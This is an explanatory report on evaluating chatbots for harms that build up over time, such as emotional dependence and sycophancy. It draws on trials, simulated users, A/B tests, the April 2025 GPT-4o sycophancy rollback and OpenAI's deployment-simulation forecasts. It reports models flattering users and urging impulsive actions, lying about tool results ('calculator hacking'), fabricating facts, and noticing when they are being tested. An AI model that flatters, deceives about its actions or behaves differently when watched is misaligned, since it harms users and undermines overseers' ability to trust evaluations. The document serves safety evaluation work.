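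Fang and colleagues randomly assigned people to use voice or text, and found less loneliness and dependence with voice after adjusting for time spent. But the assignment itself affected time spent. People averaged 4.35 minutes a day with text and 6.16 with the engaging voice. Adjusting for something the treatment has changed can bias the result, so this finding is weaker evidence of cause than a plain comparison of the groups would be.

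In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted the internal activations of Llama-3.1-70B to make it more or less "relationship-seeking", a trait that covers warmth, humour, claims of feeling and shows of personal interest. They randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to one of five versions, which they talked to for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale than the colder ones. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Yet over the month, people with the relationship-seeking versions reported more sadness when conversations ended and a stronger wish for AI companionship in future, scoring about 6 points higher on both measures. The trial found no benefit to mental or social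 health.

Kirk and colleagues assigned the versions at random, so they can attribute these differences to the model's manner. Among 1,506 people recruited separately, who had one conversation and answered questions a month later, the warmer versions had no detectable effect on the wish for companionship. People were about twice as likely to choose to say goodbye to the model after a month of use as after one conversation. Both results suggest that repetition matters, but the researchers did not randomly assign people to one conversation or a month of use, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

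About 23% of participants in the trial came to want the AI more while liking it less. The team estimated one additional case of this pattern for every 11 people who had emotional conversations with a relationship-seeking model, compared with people who had political conversations with a colder one. The pattern is a sign of possible dependence but isn't enough to diagnose it.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, ran a three-week trial with 1,364 Americans, including a control group without AI. The rest discussed personal problems every other day with an AI that agreed with them, stayed neutral or challenged them. Those with the agreeable AI rated their satisfaction with real-world social contact at 5.51 out of 7, against 5.70 for those with the neutral AI, but they spent no less time with other people.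 Random assignment supports the claim that agreeableness caused the difference in satisfaction, but the difference is small and the team had registered the measure as exploratory.

Year-long studies have had to give up random assignment or lose its effect. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to AI characters, and reached 439 of them (37%) again about 12 months later. Those who stayed heavily engaged had lower wellbeing, and spending less time with other people in person accounted for much of the link. But the researchers measured wellbeing, chatbot use and in-person time in the same follow-up survey, so they can't tell which changed first.

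Some longer studies find benefits. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, describes a six-week study in which students assigned a wellness companion app improved in wellbeing compared with students who didn't have it. In another study, texting daily with a chatbot reduced loneliness less than texting with a randomly assigned person. A fair test therefore has to compare using a model with what the person would otherwise have done, and the result may differ between someone with nobody to talk to and someone with friends.

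### Four kinds of test

Evaluators can choose among four kinds of test, which become slower and more expensive as they rely more on real people.

| Test | Approximate cost | What it compresses | What it can't compress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted long conversation | Up to $100 in model fees for eleven models at 12 turns each | An evening's chat, into minutes | Anything that happens between sessions |
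| Simulated user over many sessions | $300 and two days per simulated user, for a three-month history | Months of messages and stored memory | Changes in a real person's feelings, life or skills |
| Model started from a real history | Up to $900 in model fees per model, plus weeks of work on privacy | Months of real conversation, into one prompt | The user's reaction to the new model |
| Volunteer panel | About $130,000 in payments, and at least four weeks | Nothing | Harm that begins after the panel ends |

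In a scripted test, the user's messages are fixed or follow a set plan. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) introduced a benchmark of 16 cases, each with 12 turns in four phases of rising delusion. A second model scores each reply for confirming the delusion, enabling harm and offering help. Every model gets the same script, so the results are easy to compare. But 12 turns is a small fraction of the 350 messages that mattered in DelusionEval, and the script stays the same even if a model handles the third turn well.

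Simulated users can react to what the model under test says. To create one, an evaluator gives another model a character with goals and a state of mind, and has it talk to the model under test. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) used 30 characters and ran each one twice with the same distress, once with a delusional belief and once without. The difference between the two runs shows how the belief affects the model's safety. *SimAI* (2026) used 42 simulated vulnerable users in long conversations and found failures similar to those psychologists had found by playing such users themselves.

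Most of these tests cover one conversation. Researchers who study memory have run much longer tests. The simulator in *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026) produced an average of 155 sessions per character for a simulated week, 615 for a month and 1,991 for a quarter. It recorded the stored memory before and after each session, so a tester could find the session in which a bad habit entered. At about 16 turns a session, a quarter comes to about 31,000 turns per character. Assuming each turn takes five seconds and costs one cent, simulating those turns would take 43 hours and cost $313. The researchers tested what models remember, but a safety team could use the same design to look for drift.

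The number of simulated sessions needs checking against real use, though. A simulated quarter with 1,991 sessions has about 22 a day. In *MemUse* (2026), panel members with a monthly writing target averaged 47 sessions in four months. So a simulated quarter may contain years of ordinary use, or represent only the heaviest users.

Testing a model on real conversation histories avoids having to invent users. Moore and colleagues drew 589 histories from a collection of 391,562 messages, most exchanged with GPT-4o. They gave the model being tested the real conversation up to some message, scored its reply, and then continued with the original transcript without adding that reply. The test can therefore show that a model will endorse a delusion someone already has, but not whether the model would have led the person to that delusion.

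When Moore and colleagues reran GPT-4o on these histories, 50% of its replies were delusional, compared with 86% in the original transcripts. Some drop was likely, because they had picked passages where the chatbot had behaved badly. But the original chats may also have included stored memories and hidden instructions that the replay lacked, in which case the test understates the danger. The automated grader agreed with human judgement only 78% of the time.

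GPT-5.4 at high reasoning effort facilitated harm in 0.0% of replies, but all the histories came from 18 people. If we cautiously count each person's histories as one observation, the failure rate among people like these could still be as high as 15%, by the formula for clean tests in the previous section.

Longer histories cost more to run, but making them safe to share is the bigger obstacle. The main test has about 6,300 prompts. Adding 350 messages of 200 tokens (word fragments) to each would add about 440 million tokens, or roughly $900 at an assumed $2 per million. Eight researchers removed identifying details by hand from windows of up to 20 messages, and the team considered this infeasible for longer ones. A developer already holds far more histories than 18 people could supply, so it could run this test at a larger scale than outsiders can.

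Panels follow real people for weeks, as Kirk, Fang and Ibrahim did. If each of the 21 sessions in Kirk's trial took 15 minutes, including questions, and participants earned $12 an hour (again an assumed rate), paying 2,028 people would cost about $128,000. A four-week panel would outlast any outside evaluation window on record, so it would have to start on an early checkpoint or continue after release.

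Panels are also poor at finding rare harm. If a model seriously harms one user in 10,000 within a month, a panel of Kirk's size has an 18% chance of including at least one case. Evaluators can't ethically recruit people in crisis to raise those odds, and the people most at risk tend to leave. In the follow-up by Suh and colleagues, 74% of the people who dropped out had reported a mental-health condition, compared with 47% of those who stayed. *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI* (2026) reported that users of Ash, a mental-health chatbot, made gains in daily functioning without the feared isolation. But the study included only users who completed a survey in the fourth week, so it would have missed anyone who quit before then because the chatbot was making things worse.

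### Simulated users as a substitute for time

For failures that depend on the length of the text, simulated users can largely replace elapsed time, so evaluators can fit months of use into a three-day window. The safeguards that OpenAI described weaken as the number of messages grows, and the time between messages affects a model only through timestamps or the messages themselves. Moore and colleagues produced the effect by putting more old messages into the prompt. The same reasoning applies to stored memory, provided the tester uses the memory system that real users will have.

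The simulated text still has to resemble what real people write. In Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues' *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), the simulated user agreed to call a crisis line, then reported riding in an ambulance and arriving at hospital, apparently while still chatting with ChatGPT. The researchers say they had not calibrated this user on real conversations. *AI Psychosis* (2026), which built its simulated users from real people's Reddit histories, describes the results as stress tests rather than faithful reproductions of how a person's condition develops.

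Simulating long use with a longer prompt cannot capture changes in the person, so it would not have reproduced the results of two studies. Ibrahim and colleagues wiped the chat history after every session, but participants still felt more understood by the AI as the weeks went on. The model kept nothing between sessions, so the change must have happened in the participants. Kirk and colleagues randomly gave some participants a model with access to their earlier chats. These participants noticed, but the access had little effect on most outcomes.

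A simulated user can write that it feels attached, but that statement depends on assumptions built into another model about how attachment develops. Until someone checks those assumptions against real people, the test measures the assumptions. Researchers could fit a simulator to data from a panel and use it to predict the effects of the next model, which would at least avoid repeating the panel every time. But the predictions would be least reliable when evaluators needed them most, for a model that affects people in a new way.

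Loss of skill is an even clearer case. To learn whether a doctor who has used an AI for a year reads scans less well without it, someone has to take the AI away and test the doctor. Users' prompts and expectations also keep changing as they gain experience, as Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health*. A simulator built on first-week users would miss these changes too.

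Simulation can test only the model's side of mutual reinforcement. It can show whether a model agrees with a growing delusion, and how strongly, but not how many people would come to believe it, stop sleeping or cut off their families. The model's behavior may be enough for a decision on release, since a developer shouldn't need proof that someone was seriously harmed before fixing a model that confirms users' delusions of persecution. Estimating how many people the model will harm requires studying people.

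### How well early markers predict later harm

If dependence on a chatbot has early signs, evaluators may be able to measure them in a one-week panel instead of waiting for the harm itself. Smoking has such signs, since smokers cough years before they fall ill. Some effects of chatbot use do appear early. In Ibrahim's trial, people soon shifted towards asking the agreeable AI for advice, and the shift lasted all three weeks. In Kirk's trial, people had settled after a week on how far they saw the AI as a friend or a tool.

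Other measures would have given misleading results in a one-week test. Kirk's participants found the relationship-seeking versions most appealing at the start, when appeal was least predictive of what would follow. Sadness at the end of conversations grew over the month mainly because it rose in the last week, when people were about to lose access, so a seven-day panel would have missed that rise.

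Sharma and colleagues offer four candidate markers that a classifier can find in a transcript: treating the AI as an authority, attachment to it, reliance on it, and vulnerability. As each became more severe, signs of distorted beliefs and actions generally became more common. But the markers and the distortions came from the same conversation, and the same model graded both. The study shows that they occur together, but it couldn't follow users long enough to test whether attachment predicts harm months later.

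A year after a five-week experiment in 2024, Suh and colleagues went back to 149 people who had taken part and surveyed 114 of them. Those with stronger motives for using AI at the end of the experiment, whether for escape, company, entertainment or practical help, later reported more trouble controlling their use. Each standard deviation of overall motivation was associated with a score 0.37 points higher on a five-point scale. Whether people used AI to manage their feelings explained more of this link than how often they used it.

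That is evidence of prediction, but it is weak, because only seven of the 114 people scored above the midpoint of the problem scale and nobody has yet repeated the result in a second sample. A marker that caught 80% of such cases and wrongly flagged 20% of everyone else would flag about 27 of these 114 people, about 21 of them wrongly. That may be good enough for offering a gentle reminder to take a break, but not for restricting access.

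Motivation is also a fairly stable trait of the user, so it can help a developer decide which users to watch, but it doesn't show which of two models does more harm. To validate a marker for testing models, researchers would have to randomly assign people to different models, measure the marker early and the harm much later, and check that the model with the worse early score also did more harm.

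The 2024 experiment and its follow-up come close to such a check, but they compared amounts of use rather than models. One group had to use a chatbot for social and emotional conversations for at least ten minutes a day, while the other carried on as usual. After five weeks, the first group reported more attachment to AI, but neither group reported more dependence. A year later, Suh and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups in problematic use, dependence or loneliness after correcting for the number of comparisons. Either the early rise in attachment did not lead to these problems, or the follow-up was too small to detect them. With 69 people in one group and 45 in the other, it could reliably detect only differences of about half a standard deviation or more.

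## Comparing model versions when the costs come late

A developer with two candidate versions of a model usually tries both on users for a short time and releases the one that does better. If a version's benefits appear early and its problems appear late, this comparison can favour the worse version even when every measurement is correct.

### A worked example

Suppose version A gives each user a benefit of 10 every week. Version B gives 12 in the first week and 0.5 less each week after that, perhaps because users gradually stop checking its advice. After n weeks, A has given 10n and B has given 12n − n(n − 1)/4.

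| Week | A, total so far | B, total so far | B, that week alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 12 | 12 |
| 4 | 40 | 45 | 10.5 |
| 9 | 90 | 90 | 8 |
| 26 | 260 | 149.5 | −0.5 |

An evaluator who tests for one week picks B. The two versions' totals are equal at nine weeks. By week 26, B's users are 110.5 worse off than A's, and B has begun to do slight harm.

Testing more users for one week only makes the evaluator surer that B leads by 2. Tracking the lead as it shrinks would help. If each weekly measurement of the lead has a standard error of 0.5, the first week's lead is four standard errors from zero and looks convincing, but the decline takes about four weeks to distinguish from noise. Even then, the evaluator has to guess how it will continue. If B's benefit levelled off at 10.5 in week four, the data up to that point would be identical, and B would stay ahead permanently.

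In the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, the relationship-seeking versions' early lead in how engaging people found them shrank in a similar way. Their ratings fell by 0.17 points per session, while the colder versions' ratings rose by 0.19. At that pace the lead would have vanished after about 11 more sessions, but the trial ended before this could be tested. People rated the two kinds of model about equally helpful throughout the trial.

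### How often a longer test changes the answer

Internet companies have studied this problem for much longer than AI developers have. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the views of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Most thought that changes that help in the short run rarely hurt in the long run, and the reverse. The size of an effect often changes, however. At Pinterest, a notification badge raised the number of daily users by 7% soon after the experiment began and by 2.5% later.

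*Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) compared conclusions from 14 days of data with the effects on day 63 in 200 experiments at Netflix. The two agreed about 95% of the time. The early data did less well at finding the versions worth launching, with reported recall of 79% and 65% for versions with a clear benefit on day 63. Overall agreement can be high despite such misses if most versions make no clear difference on either date.

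The exceptions Sigerson and colleagues list are mostly changes to content quality. Facebook turned off some quality terms in its ranking formula, including one against clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active than others by most measures, but after two years they were less active. YouTube instead ranked "trashy" videos lower. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it was higher than in the comparison group.

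Flattery from a chatbot is probably more like clickbait than like a notification badge, so Netflix's 95% may be too reassuring here. Sigerson and colleagues only suggest that chatbots may have a similar problem.

These companies also measure success mainly by whether people come back and spend money, but people may keep coming back to a chatbot that is bad for them. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that after a message expressing romantic interest, from either the user or the chatbot, the rest of the conversation was more than twice as long on average. A developer who measured success by the number of messages would score those conversations as successes, however long the test lasted.

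### Training on short-term feedback

The same mistake can shape a model during training. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a reward signal scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. If the score is based on users' immediate reactions, it doesn't count harm that appears in week nine. Over many training steps, this can produce a model that flatters people without intending to.

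Meta has trained on this kind of signal. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, built a reward model to predict which of Meta AI's answers users would mark with a heart, which happens to about 0.1% of messages. They then trained three versions, giving predicted hearts no weight, some weight or more weight, and tested them on live users. The version with the most weight received 28% more hearts than the baseline, but its helpfulness score was 16% lower. It also used "bye" in 2.8% of its answers, against 0.72% for the baseline. Users often give hearts to friendly farewells, so training had rewarded ending the conversation.

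Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because people who gave more on their first day were more likely to be active in the second week. But satisfied users may both give hearts and return, so training a model to collect hearts wouldn't necessarily bring anyone back. Across ten earlier model versions, the reward model's scores correlated at 0.95 with changes in the rate of hearts from real users. These scores help forecast hearts, but they provide no evidence about harms that hearts don't reflect.

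Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested a remedy on shopping chatbots built on small Llama models. A larger model played the shoppers, who could not see the products' features and had to ask the chatbot. When the chatbot was trained on ratings given right after the conversation, satisfaction rose but the value of the shoppers' choices fell. The chatbot had begun to claim that products had features they lacked. In the remedy, a model simulated the outcome of each purchase before the shopper gave a rating. Training on these later ratings raised both satisfaction and the value of the choices.

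Liang and colleagues also tried the two kinds of chatbot on 200 people.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after a simulated outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating right after the chat (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating once people knew what they had bought | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Comparing only the immediate ratings would have shown almost no difference. But simulating later outcomes requires knowing which outcome to simulate. Simulating how six months of agreeable advice affects a marriage is much harder than checking whether a television has the promised resolution.

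### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case of user feedback favouring a worse version is an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The update made the model markedly more sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI had combined several changes, including some meant to make better use of feedback, memory and fresher data. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that one of them added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

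Before launch, the new version generally looked good in OpenAI's offline evaluations, which score answers to fixed sets of prompts. OpenAI also ran A/B tests, which give two versions to separate groups of users, and the small number of people who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers, however, said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy in its launch process, and it launched the update because of the positive signals from users.

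Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), for the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, that users in the A/B test preferred this version's answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that the version was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly. Three employees said the team had set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. According to OpenAI, sycophancy was not explicitly flagged in hands-on testing. The two accounts therefore differ on how specific the warning was, which matters because a specific warning is much easier to turn into a test.

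| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | Began the rollout |
| Friday 25 April | Completed the rollout |
| Saturday 26 and Sunday 27 April | Watched early use and feedback, and concluded by Sunday that the model was not behaving as intended |
| Late on Sunday 27 April | Changed the system prompt, the model's standing instructions, to reduce the effect |
| Monday 28 April | Began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours |
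| Friday 2 May | Published its detailed account |

Users began complaining about GPT-4o immediately. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, Willison (2025) quotes an exchange in which the model called a joke business idea "genius". The user who posted it reported that the model told them to invest $30,000. OpenAI also acknowledged more serious effects, including answers that fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

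In its first statement, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The timeline only partly fits the worked example, because the fault was plain within three days of the start of the rollout and OpenAI didn't need months of data to find it. It needed to test for flattery before launch, which it could have done, and to give more weight to its testers' doubts. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, its competitor Anthropic had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022.

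A longer A/B test with the same measures might well have led to the same decision, since users were already coming back more often. Two results from Ibrahim and colleagues support this. They had 500 people talk briefly to unlabelled agreeable, neutral and challenging AIs, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the agreeable one. In their separate three-week trial, people with the agreeable AI kept finding their conversations more helpful and feeling better afterwards than people with the other two. The drawback appeared only when the researchers asked about satisfaction with social contact outside the chat.

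Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the late-March version OpenAI rolled back to was also too sycophantic, but that OpenAI did not go back further because it did not want to lose that version's gains in maths, science and coding. An A/B test shows only the difference between two versions, so it can miss a fault they share. To catch that, evaluators need a fixed standard for flattery or a comparison with an older version.

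### Measuring effects that grow over months

Google faced a cost that took months to develop. Showing more search ads brings more clicks at first, but people who keep seeing poor ads learn to ignore them. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, describe how they measured this learning.

The immediate effect of a new ad setting drifts with the seasons and other changes to the system, and this drift can be larger than the effect of users' learning, so running an ordinary A/B test for longer was not enough. Hohnhold and colleagues instead randomly assigned browsers, identified by cookies, to two groups and first compared them under identical settings to check that they started out alike. They then kept one group on the old setting and the other on the new one, usually for about three months, before giving both the same setting again.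 Any remaining difference in how often people clicked had to come from what they had experienced during the trial.

This design gives no results until the treatment ends, so they added another group. Each day they randomly drew browsers from a large pool that normally had the old setting and gave them the new one for that day only. They could then compare these browsers with those that had been on the new setting for weeks. Both groups saw ads under the same setting on the same day, so a difference in clicking showed how much long exposure had changed people.

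In the worked example, an evaluator using this method would find the following in week nine, provided B's decline comes from changes in its users:

| Group | Benefit in week nine |
|---|---|
| On A throughout | 10 |
| On A until now, trying B for the first time | 12 |
| On B throughout | 8 |

People using B for the first time do better than people on A by 2 a week, and a one-week test can show only this difference. People who have used B throughout do worse than first-time users by 4 a week, which is the effect of long use. These long-term users therefore now do worse than people on A by 2 a week.

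Across ten changes to Google's ads, users' willingness to click gradually moved towards a new level, rising or falling with the quality of the ads they had seen. Hohnhold and colleagues used these studies to predict long-term effects from short-term measurements. Google then cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about 50% over two years, which the team says was good for both users and the business. Their model had very few data points, because each one required a study of about three months. It also did not cover changes to the user interface, which they found much harder to predict.

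Even a three-month test can be too short. Participants in the workshop held by Sigerson and colleagues said that changes to content ranking on social media can take about a month to reach half their long-term effect on daily use. If half of the remaining effect appears each month, a seven-day test shows about 15% of the long-term effect, a 14-day test 28% and a 90-day test 88%. At Pandora, a music service, changing the number of ads could have more than twice as much effect after a year as after two months.

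### Long comparisons of chat models

Trials of chat models have used parts of this approach, but over shorter periods. *When LLMs Can't Help* (2025) compared versions of a nutrition chatbot for seven weeks, whereas B takes nine weeks to lose its lead in the worked example. Use fell over time in every group. If the researchers had studied only the most advanced version, they could have blamed the decline on a fault in that version rather than on fading novelty.

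*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) also followed people after the trial ended. One group had talked to a companion chatbot every day and the other had played word games. In the follow-up survey, 14 of 65 people in the chatbot group (22%) said they had continued after the study, compared with 40 of 65 in the word-game group (62%). This is some evidence that the chatbot was not unusually habit-forming for the average participant. But six of the 14 were still using the chatbot, and a group of 65 is too small to rule out dependence in a small minority.

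Simulated users are a poor substitute for these follow-ups. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026) points out that the evaluator would have to predict a real person's reaction from the simulated user's, then predict the long-term outcome from that reaction. Errors in both predictions would affect the result.

Chat models also change too quickly for developers to simply copy Google's design. For example, a three-month comparison begun at the launch of Claude Opus 4.5 would still have been running when its successor came out. Sigerson and colleagues list experimenting on products that keep changing as an unsolved problem. A developer could instead run the long experiment on one part of a model's development, such as training on thumbs-up ratings, and apply what it learns to later models. However, the result may not apply to a very different kind of change. Workshop participants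 generally found that early measures work well only for experiments of the same kind as those used to develop them.

### Choices for the evaluator

Developers can keep a randomly chosen comparison group on the old version after everyone else moves to the new one. Collis, in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, describes how platforms such as Facebook exclude a group of users from all their experiments to measure the combined effect of many changes over a long period.

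The group can be small when testing for average effects. With about 400 people on each version, an evaluator has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, the size of the drop in social satisfaction that Ibrahim and colleagues found. With 10,000 on each, the evaluator has the same chance of detecting a difference of 0.04. Detecting rare harms takes far more people. A rise from one case in 10,000 users to two would take about 235,000 people on each version to detect.

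Keeping people on an old version also has a drawback, since that version may lack safety improvements. The developer could give both groups urgent fixes and hold back only the change under study. It should decide in advance how much harm in either group would end the experiment.

Evaluators should keep measuring after the trial ends and include what happens outside the chat. They could ask people weeks later whether they had followed the model's advice and whether they regretted it. As with volunteer panels, this follow-up should include the people who dropped out. If both groups move to the same model at the end, evaluators also have to decide whether to keep or clear saved memories. Keeping them measures changes in the users and the memories together, while clearing them comes closer to measuring changes in the users alone.

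Qualitative warnings should be able to block a launch. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI committed to treating behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B tests look good and nobody can measure the problem precisely. It also planned to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and, in some cases, to run an early trial with volunteers.

Testers' instincts can also be wrong. The GPT-4o case is known because the warning turned out to be right, and it is unclear how often similar worries prove unfounded. A workable rule would be to pause the launch while someone designs a test for the worry. If testers say the model "felt off", people could compare a few hundred of its answers with those of several older versions, which might take a day or two. If nobody can design a suitable test, a named person should decide whether to launch, and record why.

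## Simulating a deployment before release

An A/B test shows how a new model behaves with real users, but only once some of them are using it. A developer can learn part of this earlier by having the new model write the next reply in conversations people have had with the current model. OpenAI calls this deployment simulation. Williams and colleagues used it to forecast how often new ChatGPT models would misbehave, then compared the forecasts with what happened after release.

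Most safety tests can't forecast how often a model will fail in real use, because their designers choose difficult prompts. A model that fails on 10% of those prompts might fail in one real conversation in a thousand or one in a million.

### From old conversations to a forecast

The method has six steps.

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, after removing identifying details. Keep each conversation up to the chosen message and delete the rest.
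2. Have the candidate model write the next reply, under conditions as close as possible to those of the real product.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking. Williams and colleagues used an automated audit.
4. Write grading instructions for each kind of misbehaviour, old or new, and freeze them.
5. Have a grader model apply the instructions to the new replies. The share it flags is the forecast.
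6. After release, apply the same instructions to real conversations with the new model and report how far off the forecasts were.

Williams and colleagues forecast the rate of a behaviour as (K + ½)/(N + 1), where K is the number of simulated replies the grader flags and N is the total. If the grader flags 30 of 200,000 replies, the forecast is about 15 per 100,000. They used this formula instead of K/N so that a behaviour that never appears gets a small forecast rather than zero. With no flags in 200,000 replies, the forecast would be 0.25 per 100,000.

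Keeping the grader's instructions fixed ensures that a difference between forecast and outcome can't come from a change in grading. But if the grader misses half of all cases both before and after release, the forecast can look accurate even though both figures are half the true rate. Anyone judging a forecast should therefore also check how well the grader's judgments match people's.

### How close the forecasts came

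The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. It tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven involved unsafe content or conduct towards users, such as hate, help with violence or encouraging emotional dependence. The other nine were mostly forms of dishonesty, such as making up a tool's results.

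The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before release. After release, it made the simulation more realistic and registered revised forecasts on 20 April, before looking at the outcomes for the first time the next day.

Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with two simpler forecasts. For the first, they assumed that each behaviour would stay as common as it had been with the previous model. For the second, they used OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. These prompts covered nine of the 20 behaviours.

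The simulation did best at predicting whether a behaviour would become more or less common. Across the nine behaviours that both methods covered, the real rate changed at least 1.5-fold from one model to the next in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%), and the difficult prompts did so in seven (54%). Only four of the 13 cases come from GPT-5.4, and of those the simulation got all four right and the difficult prompts two. Three of the difficult prompts' six misses concerned extremist content. Every model had a failure rate of 0.0% on those prompts, so they could not reveal any change.

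Whether a rate will rise or fall is easier to predict than the rate itself, partly because the team compared the new model's simulated rate with the old model's simulated rate. If the simulation makes both models look better than they are, the comparison can still be right, but the forecast of the actual rate will be wrong. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. For a forecast of 10 per 100,000, the real rate would therefore lie between 6.7 and 15 about half the time. The largest errors were much larger than this.

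These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

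The simulation predicted the threefold rise in lying about tools almost exactly, but it missed a similar rise in encouraging emotional reliance. Of the 20 forecasts, 12 were too low and seven too high, so a developer should probably not treat them as cautious estimates.

Overall, the simulation did no better than assuming that nothing would change. Williams and colleagues scored each forecast by how unlikely it made the observed number of cases. The simulation scored better on 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse. Its gain on lying about tools roughly cancelled its loss on fabricated facts, and it also did worse on calculator hacking. Its average would have been slightly worse even without calculator hacking.

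The simulation was closer to the actual rate than the no-change forecast for eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed at least 1.5-fold, compared with three of the other nine. Its advantage on large changes is useful because they matter most to a decision on release, but a developer doesn't know in advance which behaviours will change that much.

The simulation's advantage over the difficult prompts in forecasting GPT-5.4's rates is also uncertain. The simulation did better in the final analysis (p = 0.047), but the team does not count this as confirmation because it had corrected an error in the forecasts from the difficult prompts after seeing the outcomes. In the original forecasts, made before release, the simulation did not clearly beat either alternative.

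### Calculator hacking

Calculator hacking appeared with GPT-5.1, which used its web browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. Williams and colleagues know of no other significant new form of misalignment in ChatGPT conversations over these releases.

The team's audit of a simulated deployment of GPT-5.1 found calculator hacking, so a new model can show a new habit when it responds to old conversations. But the team ran this test after the habit was known, and the habit was fairly common, so the result is weak evidence that an audit would find a rarer or subtler one.

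OpenAI's forecast for GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low. In 100 million replies, OpenAI would have expected 1,700 cases and seen 35,200. To find out why its forecasts missed, the team reran GPT-5.4 on the model's own conversations. The model and prompts were the same as in real use, so any remaining difference had to come from the simulation or from chance. Most of the largest errors remained. The team estimates that without the simulation's flaws, the largest forecast error would have been about 2.5-fold.

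The researchers suspect the main flaw was that they generated the replies with different software from ChatGPT's own, which they have since corrected. A developer can look for such flaws before release by simulating the current model, whose real rates are already known. If the simulation gives 2 cases per 100,000 and real use gives 11, the forecast of that behaviour in the new model deserves little weight.

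### Whether the model can tell it is a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, or may be. It can make test results misleading no matter how many runs evaluators do. OpenAI reported in March 2026 that it had already influenced the results of alignment tests.

In the study by Williams and colleagues, the usual giveaways of a traditional test were exam-style questions and requests to put the answer in a file called "solution.py". Real conversations contain fewer such cues, and a simulation built on them inherits this advantage. The team measured awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways:

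| Measure | Real conversations | Simulated | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate copy of the model, when asked, labels the record a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9–100% |
| The model's reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% in alignment tests, none in ability tests |
| The model's reasoning considers how it will be graded or overseen | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76.0% |

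In most of the real conversations that the model mistook for tests, users were trying out its abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

This is good evidence that GPT-5.2 could rarely tell simulated chats from real ones. It is weaker evidence about the few conversations where serious misbehaviour was possible, because an average over hundreds of thousands of chats could hide a difference in those few. In about 29% of transcripts from Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, the model considered that it might be in a test. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, this was especially common in scenarios about resisting shutdown and working with high autonomy.

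Later models notice tests more often. Apollo compared two OpenAI models at the same reasoning setting. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning mentioned being under evaluation in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs of one test.

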